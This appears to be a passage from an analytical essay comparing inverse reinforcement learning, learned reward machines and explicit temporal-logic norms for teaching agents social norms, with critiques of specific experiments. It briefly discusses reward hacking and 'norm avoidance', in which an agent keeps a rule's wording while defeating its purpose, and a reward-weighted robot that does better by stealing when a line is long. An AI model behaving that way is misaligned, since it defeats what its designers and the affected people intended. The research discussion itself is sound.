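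Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on this problem. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. Their formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the vacuuming norm in CleaningWorld.

### Adding the missing memory to the state

A defender of IRL can reply that the designer should have included the person's current wishes in the state. According to Kasenberg and colleagues, this reply depends on one of three assumptions.

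The first is that designers can foresee which past events will matter. They answer that knowing this in advance is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". That goes too far, because the shop's state in the earlier example records whether the customer has paid, and an apprentice could use that record to learn either honest shopping or theft. Still, designers of a general-purpose robot would surely overlook some events that matter.

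The state could also include everything that might matter. In the limit, this is the agent's whole history, so the apprentice never sees the same state twice and has nothing to generalize from. A short record is sometimes enough, as in the three-state example, where the agent needs to remember only one earlier state. But a consent signal can be arbitrarily old, and about 11% of the time a record of the last ten steps would contain no signal.

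Third, the agent could change its own state space as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference already does this, because the automaton for each candidate norm stores the history needed to evaluate that norm. They grant that other methods could learn a reward and the necessary memory together, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, but they doubt that anyone could interpret the result well enough for ethical use. This is a large concession, because it means their objection applies only to IRL without memory.

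They also concede that norm inference needs someone to supply its propositions, such as "the person has consented". IRL usually needs someone to pick its features by hand, too.

Wu and Lin (2018) responded early to the 2017 paper but missed the problem. Their method, described in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewards an agent for actions that people nearly always take in a given state and penalizes it for actions that people almost never take. Wu and Lin say the method can learn temporally complex norms if the agent keeps a queue of recent human actions for each state, so that abandoned norms drop out. The queue handles norms that change over time, but not norms that depend on history. In the three-state example, the middle state's queue would contain equal numbers of both actions however often the agent updated it. None of their three experiments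 tests the queue.

### What Markovian rewards can express

David Abel and Michael Littman defended reinforcement learning as a framework for ethics in 2016 and later helped to establish its limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each type includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

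In one example with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state, which two policies do. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that break the rule by repeating one action are optimal as well. The same problem arises when an agent must move through a grid in a single direction but may choose which one. Some conventions have this form, such as keeping left or keeping right as long as you don't switch. LTL can easily express that convention as "always left, or always right".

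This limit differs from the one the Tufts group had in mind. All the policies in the example are memoryless, and the difficulty is in approving of several of them without approving of their mixtures. An apprentice learning from a single demonstrator who keeps left needs only a reward for keeping left. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or reports that none exists. The algorithm would find a reward for the consent robot.

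Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm the general point behind that example. Any memoryless policy that picks a definite action in each state is optimal under some Markovian reward. They consider this too weak a test, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

Rewards do worse by that stricter test. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by strict priorities, such as the Tufts planner's, which puts norms before rewards. This supports keeping norms separate from rewards, although in a finite MDP a large enough penalty for violations would still make the same policy optimal.

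They also identify tasks that neither approach can express in general. "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. A reward can express this for one known environment, but no single reward can express it for every environment. LTL can't express it either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. A duty to leave a patient able to withdraw consent also concerns what could happen.

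All these results depend on how the designer describes the world. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limits in the 2021 result as applying to rewards that are Markovian with respect to the same state space as the task. A richer state space can remove some of these limits.

### Learning the memory from behavior

A reward machine is a finite automaton that changes state when certain propositions become true and gives a reward at each change. Combining it with the MDP produces a larger MDP in which the reward is Markovian. Norm inference uses the same product construction, but tracks whether the agent has satisfied a formula instead of assigning numerical rewards. Since 2024, researchers have learned reward machines from behavior alone, an approach close to the third possibility that Kasenberg and colleagues described.

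Topper and colleagues search for the machine that best explains a demonstrator who usually, but not always, picks the better action. They cite earlier work in which memoryless IRL often earned no reward on tasks that depend on history, which is better evidence for the Tufts argument than the consent experiment. In one of their three tests, the demonstrator delivers weak coffee for a reward of 1 or strong coffee for a reward of 2. The demonstrator averaged 1.37 per episode. The apprentice averaged 2.0 because it learned the reward despite the demonstrator's mistakes and did not repeat them. A method that only sorts behavior into acceptable and unacceptable could not have learned that strong coffee is worth more.

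The method requires the number of machine states and the possible reward values in advance, and it used between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per task. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the method also has no guarantee that the data can identify the right machine.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a guarantee under stronger assumptions. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the reward machine must be in a different state after each history. In the three-state example, the demonstrator goes right after coming from the left and left after coming from the right, so the apprentice would conclude that the machine needs at least two states. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, finds the smallest machine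 consistent with them, and then uses ordinary IRL to fill in the rewards.

This method provably recovers a machine that leads to the same behavior as the true one, if the apprentice knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after every history up to a certain length. That length is the number of world states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4×4 grid, the limit is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough, and the solver took less than a second.

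In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it is rewarded forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets a small immediate reward and then nothing. Either way, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. An observer can't tell the two histories apart, and more than 1,000 machines fit the data. A learner can distinguish success from failure only if the demonstrator behaves differently afterward, as people do when they apologize.

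These methods still need someone to define their propositions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement too. On a 4×4 grid, its program inferred both the reward machine and which cells the robot treated as the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone. It also recovered the patrol task, taking about an hour when it could choose which histories to query and two hours when it examined them all. Shehab and colleagues call this a foundational step and not yet a practical tool, because it assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. The propositions it finds are also unnamed groups of cells. A person would have to work out that one of them means "danger", which supports the Tufts group's concern that learned propositions may be hard to interpret.

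Propositions can also come from pretrained models. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a reward machine from a task description, and a vision-language model identifies which propositions are true in each camera image. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the system tracks the probability that the reward machine is in each state. RM-VLM had higher success rates than other methods that use vision-language models for rewards on a grid world, a robot arm and a 3D collecting game. It learns from instructions rather than demonstrations, but an apprentice that watches people could recognize propositions in the same way.

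Direct imitation also needs memory. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) explains that a memoryless robot can only average the different actions an expert takes after different histories, and it gives the robot an external memory. IRL without memory still fails on norms that depend on history, but designers no longer need LTL to provide that memory.

### Norm inference with a demonstrator that has no norms

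The case for norm inference also depends on it doing little harm when there is no norm to find. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this on a 4×4 grid. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The demonstrator followed the best policy, but 20% of its moves went in a wrong direction. The apprentice saw 30 trajectories of 30 steps and had one proposition per cell. It then planned and acted on every norm its search had shortlisted.

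Many of these norms earned the apprentice nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The paper plots the results but gives no count of the norms that came close, and it includes neither an IRL apprentice nor a random one for comparison. An IRL baseline would have been more useful than a random one, since IRL was designed for this setting. Rewards average zero, so a random walker would earn about nothing over many trials, while the best of 16 cells is worth about 1.8 per step on average.

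The test is also easy for norm inference. When rewards depend only on the cell, a good plan is usually to go to a valuable cell and stay in or near it. The norm "Always be in that cell" describes this plan well, and its violation cost is the discounted number of steps spent elsewhere. Minimizing that cost is the same as maximizing a discounted reward of 1 for each step in the cell. The paper doesn't report whether the search found norms of this kind. If it did, it succeeded by finding a simple reward function and writing it as a rule.

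### Ascribing norms and ascribing desires

Kasenberg and colleagues interpret the grid result using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. If a robot vacuum is heading for its charger, the physical stance predicts its movements from the currents in its motors. The design stance predicts them from its purpose, since its makers built it to recharge when the battery is low. The intentional stance treats it as an agent that wants a clean floor and believes it needs power to get one. Dennett argues that the intentional stance can predict well even if the thing has no beliefs or desires.

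They argue that inferring norms means taking something like Dennett's intentional stance toward the demonstrator. The learner assumes that the demonstrator has an objective people can reason and talk about, and often that it remembers past events. Like Dennett's stance, this assumption can be useful even when it is false, and they cite the grid as an example. They admit that a reward maximizer could be said to "desire" reward, but object that it has no explicit objective and no memory beyond what its environment records.

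But inferring a reward is also a way of ascribing desires. The article by Russell and colleagues that prompted the Tufts critique describes IRL as inferring the preferences of a rational or nearly rational actor. Shehab and colleagues suggest using IRL and reward machines to infer people's intentions. In psychology, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand each other's actions by inverse planning, asking what goals would make an action sensible. Julian Jara-Ettinger later reviewed such work in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*. Dennett's strategy is also to predict what a rational agent would do given its beliefs and desires, which is closer to IRL than to looking for a rule. Reward machines weaken the point about memory too, because a learner that infers one ascribes memory to the demonstrator.

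Neither method, as the Tufts group defines them, fully adopts the intentional stance. Both assume that the demonstrator knows how the world works, so neither can attribute a mistake to a false belief. If a caregiver misheard a patient and gave unwanted care, the learner would infer that the caregiver had a different reward or norm.

Norm inference also has a problem that the grid test could not detect, because the test measured only reward. If a demonstrator merely likes a corner, the apprentice may infer an obligation to be there. This mistake is harmless if the apprentice only has to copy the demonstrator, but not if it judges others by the inferred rule or ranks the rule above its other goals.

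## Which approach explains itself and carries over to new situations

Learned reward machines address much of the argument about memory, but explicit norms may have other advantages. In 2018 Kasenberg and colleagues credited norms with "greater interpretability and generalizability", but they gave no argument for this in the paper and said that interpretability was not its main focus. Later work from the same laboratory bears on both claims.

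### Giving a rule as a reason

Suppose someone asks a shopping robot why it left a watch behind. A robot with an explicit norm can answer that it had no money for the watch and must not leave with unpaid goods. Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that only an agent with explicit norms can give a genuine explanation, because it can point to the norm it followed and, if two norms conflicted, to the one it gave up. An agent with a learned reward function only ranks outcomes. The ranking doesn't represent conflicts between norms, so the agent cannot explain its choice as resolving one.

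Explicit norms should also be easier to correct. If a shop starts giving away samples, a programmer can add an exception to the formula. Changing a norm is harder once it has been trained into an agent's behavior. With normative restraining bolts, a method that penalizes a reinforcement learner for violating norms, designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms change, according to AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective.

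The Tufts planner also maximizes a reward, as Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz explain in their 2020 poster *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. It can explain its decisions because it keeps track of which formula each penalty came from. A reward function with a labeled penalty of 50 for each collision would support similar answers, such as "pushing past you would have saved three steps and lost 50 points". Such explanations depend on the parts of the objective having names that people understand, which is possible with weights on a few named features but not with the weights of a large neural network.

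### Asking a robot why it bought the glasses

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that answers questions about a robot's choices. The robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave with as many items as possible and a rule against stealing, and the rule against stealing always takes priority. It buys the glasses and leaves.

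The rules are written in an extension of LTL that can refer to objects, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one. The rule against stealing is

$$\langle o\rangle.\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{leave}\wedge\mathit{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\mathit{bought}(o)),$$

where $\langle o\rangle$ tells the planner to count the objects for which the robot breaks the rule.

A person can ask which rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke. "Why" questions take more work, and the answer depends on what the system finds:

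- **The event never happened.** Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
- **Nothing else was possible.** Asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
- **An alternative was just as good.** Asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided this without breaking more important rules. If the person asks how, it describes buying the watch instead.
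- **The alternative was worse.** Asked why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that doing so would have broken more important rules. It can then describe the alternative, which was to buy the watch and steal the glasses.

For the last two, the system makes a new plan that must lead to a different outcome, and compares it with what the robot did.

To translate a formula into English, the program first moves the negation to the front, so that "always not" becomes "not ever". It then picks an action as the main verb, here "leave the store", and attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which". The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

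This works only for formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" in front of a combination of simple conditions. The program can't translate the consent norm, which has an "until" nested inside an "always", or the norm to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The Tufts case against Markovian rewards depends on norms that refer to history, and many of these are too complex for the translator. Kasenberg and colleagues expect to extend it, but doubt that every formula has a coherent English version.

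The evaluation used data from 89 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read five dialogues and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they understood what the robot meant, whether they understood how it makes decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. One group read the system's real answers. Another read vague answers that mentioned no particular rule, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." A third read the same content as the first, but with the formulas transcribed almost word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

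The real answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two questions about understanding. The type of answer accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings on the first question, 28% on the second, and 12% for trust. The real answers earned more trust than the transcribed formulas ($p=.004$), but their advantage over the vague answers was not statistically significant ($p=.060$). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study confirmed their prediction that the real answers would earn more trust than both alternatives.

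The transcribed formulas did not score significantly better than the vague answers on any question. In this study, a formula helped people only after a program had turned it into readable English, which casts doubt on the claim that explicit norms are interpretable in themselves.

The study also used rules that the researchers had written, along with an English phrase for each proposition. Participants did not have to interpret a shortlist of competing formulas, which is what norm inference produces. The ratings measured whether people felt they understood the robot, but a better test would be whether they could predict what it would do next. The study did not include a robot that explained itself by its rewards, so it does not directly compare the two approaches.

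A clear explanation of an agent's behavior may still not justify it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that facts about how people behave can't by themselves establish how anyone ought to behave. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated racist remarks. They argue that anyone who adds the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, must then justify that premise. They would take principles from ethical theory and use observation only to establish the facts that those principles depend on.

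They largely agree with Arnold and colleagues that machines need explicit principles, but their objection applies to norm inference as much as to IRL. If a robot infers the rule "I must pay before I leave" from watching shoppers, its basis for the rule is ultimately that those shoppers paid, though a person who hears the rule can at least dispute it.

### What carries over to a new place

A rule against leaving with unpaid goods applies at exits that no demonstrator used and in shops that the apprentice has never entered, which is the argument that norms generalize. Defenders of IRL make the same argument for rewards, and a penalty for having unpaid goods at an exit transfers as easily as the rule does. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on the vocabulary used to express the norm or reward, since neither a duty to stand on one particular floor tile nor a reward for standing there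 would transfer.

The one real difference is that a reward assigns a fixed penalty to violations, and that penalty may be wrong in a new setting. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per time step and 50 for stealing. In a shop with short lines, it always pays. If the line would take more than 50 steps, it does better to steal (ignoring discounting). A rule with strict priority, like the one in the 2019 study, has no such threshold, but the weighted norms in the earlier Tufts planner do, because they also assign fixed penalties.

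### The supermarket experiment

The laboratory's temporal-logic methods were too slow for large problems, so Scheutz and Little tried a much simpler one. If demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the apprentice treats that action as obligatory in that state for that task. If they take different actions, it treats them all as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden unless someone provides instruction or evidence to the contrary. The apprentice then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

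If two shoppers walk from the entrance to the baskets by different aisles, the apprentice can choose either aisle at the entrance. Once it enters one, every step is obligatory until the paths meet again.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, a grid of 19 by 23 squares (437 states), where the task was to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the store. The demonstrator was a reward maximizer trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. It gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and lost 1 point per step and 50 per norm violation. After 2,500 training episodes, it supplied 1,000 demonstrations.

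Of the 437 squares, 88 were either inaccessible or next to the baskets. The apprentice found a single obligatory action in 278 of the other 349, or 80%. Averaged over 100 runs, it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learner took about 1,500 episodes to do well. Maximum-entropy IRL took about 50 hours, but it recovered a reward similar to the demonstrator's, with 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and a penalty of 1 per step.

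The apprentice's speed is less impressive because it starts with the expert's action already filled in for most of the store and has little left to learn. Its training curve also omits the 2,500 episodes that the expert needed first. A fairer comparison would be with behavior cloning, which copies recorded actions without calling them duties, but Scheutz and Little leave that for future work. With 1,000 demonstrations and no chance events, cloning would probably do about as well, which would mean the gain comes from the demonstrations rather than the norms.

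The 50 hours may have more to do with this implementation than with IRL, since Ziebart and colleagues had fitted the same kind of model to Pittsburgh's far larger road network in 2008. Scheutz and Little also complain that the recovered reward is useless for learning normative principles. As they describe it, the reward does lack a counterpart to the 50-point penalty. But walking into a shelf presumably wastes a step too, so the step cost alone could explain why the expert avoided shelves. The demonstrations may have contained little evidence of a separate norm.

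The safety result is stronger. On the full shopping task, a Q-learner could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training, which would matter a lot in a shop with real customers. An apprentice avoids this if it takes only actions it has seen well-behaved experts take, provided that its actions always have the expected effect and the state records everything relevant.

The apprentice still learns a strange sort of norm. The expert was maximizing reward, so the only action it ever took in a square may just be the quickest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this.

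The rules also fail in unfamiliar states. If a robot skids onto a square where it has never seen a demonstrator, the rules forbid every action, including those that would get it out. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it reaches a familiar square, or consult a language model. They also say the rules may not transfer to a supermarket with a different layout. The recovered reward might transfer better, because "reach the baskets quickly" makes sense in any store, provided that the program stores the location as "next to the baskets" rather than as coordinates. Scheutz and Little did not test either approach in a second store.

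More demonstrations can improve the apprentice. If one shopper takes a good route to the baskets and another takes a good route to the checkout, the apprentice can combine the two and outperform both shoppers. An apprentice with a reward function can also find a route that nobody has shown it.

A second algorithm looks for more general duties by finding the locations that several trajectories share and checking which propositions changed between those locations. From two shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and reach the exit. These rules could apply in another store, and they support explanations such as "I had to pay before leaving".

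But some of the four inferred duties are steps in a shopping trip rather than norms. Nobody has a duty to put something in a basket, and the simulation also lets shoppers use carts. The simulator monitors twelve norms, including bans on taking another player's cart, blocking the exit and standing too close to people. Only one of the inferred duties, paying, clearly matches one of these norms. The duties were inferred from only two trips. More trips would probably remove the duty to take a basket, but they would not remove the duty to buy something if every demonstrator came to shop.

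### The spirit of a norm and norms nobody states

An agent can behave badly by following a correct rule too literally. A shopper who flees a fire with an unpaid carton of milk breaks the rule against shoplifting, but most people wouldn't call this stealing. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's purpose. They consider reinforcement learning and other purely data-driven methods inadequate for capturing it, and call for combining learning from data with common-sense inference. The criticism also applies to the laboratory's own formulas, since $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{steal}$ includes neither a definition of stealing nor a reason why it is wrong.

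An agent can also follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designer wanted. For instance, an agent might bring about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Writing a norm down makes such loopholes easier for people to find, but it doesn't close them.

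Language models are an obvious source of common sense. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) at the Tufts laboratory used ambiguous requests to test whether these models know everyday norms. For example, someone who asks for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty presumably wants the clean one if they are serving drinks, but a dirty one if they are washing up. The researchers wrote 120 scenes, showed them to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the expected object got or tied for the most votes, and generated 9,000 variations from those.

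They tested twelve models: Granite-3.1 (2 and 8 billion parameters), Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 billion), Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion), Qwen-2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. When the prompt described the scene in English and in formal logic, the models chose the expected object 44% of the time on average. When it also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1 went from 59.6% to 99.6%.

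This supports the idea that an agent behaves better when someone tells it the rule. It doesn't support writing the rule in logic, because the list of norms was in plain English and adding the formal description of the scene made almost no difference on average. The low scores without the list are harder to interpret, because people often disagreed about these scenes too. Depending on the norm, 31% to 65% of their answers named only the expected object, though many others included it among several choices. A model that picked a different object may have made a reasonable guess that the list then ruled out. All twelve models are also well behind those of late 2026, and ten of them are small, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

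For language models, the closest counterpart to norm inference is deriving written principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual alternative is a reward model, a neural network trained on such choices to score answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that would explain each choice, then merged similar ones and kept those that best predicted the data. To test whether the principles carried information, they reversed the preferences in a dataset. A model with principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs agreed with 66% of new reversed pairs, compared with 27% for a model without them. They expected that a reward model with extensive data might still do better but be less interpretable. However, in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 70 pairs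 to write criteria with which a small model scored 80.9% on a standard test, ahead of the 78.2% scored by a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The criteria added only about 6.5 points, so most of the ability was already in the model that applied them. Written principles may also only partly explain a model's verdicts. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's verdict matched a simple majority vote of the principles it was given only 73% of the time, or 78% after they refined the principles. A list of principles doesn't specify how to settle conflicts between them, whereas the Tufts planner settles them with explicit weights and priorities.
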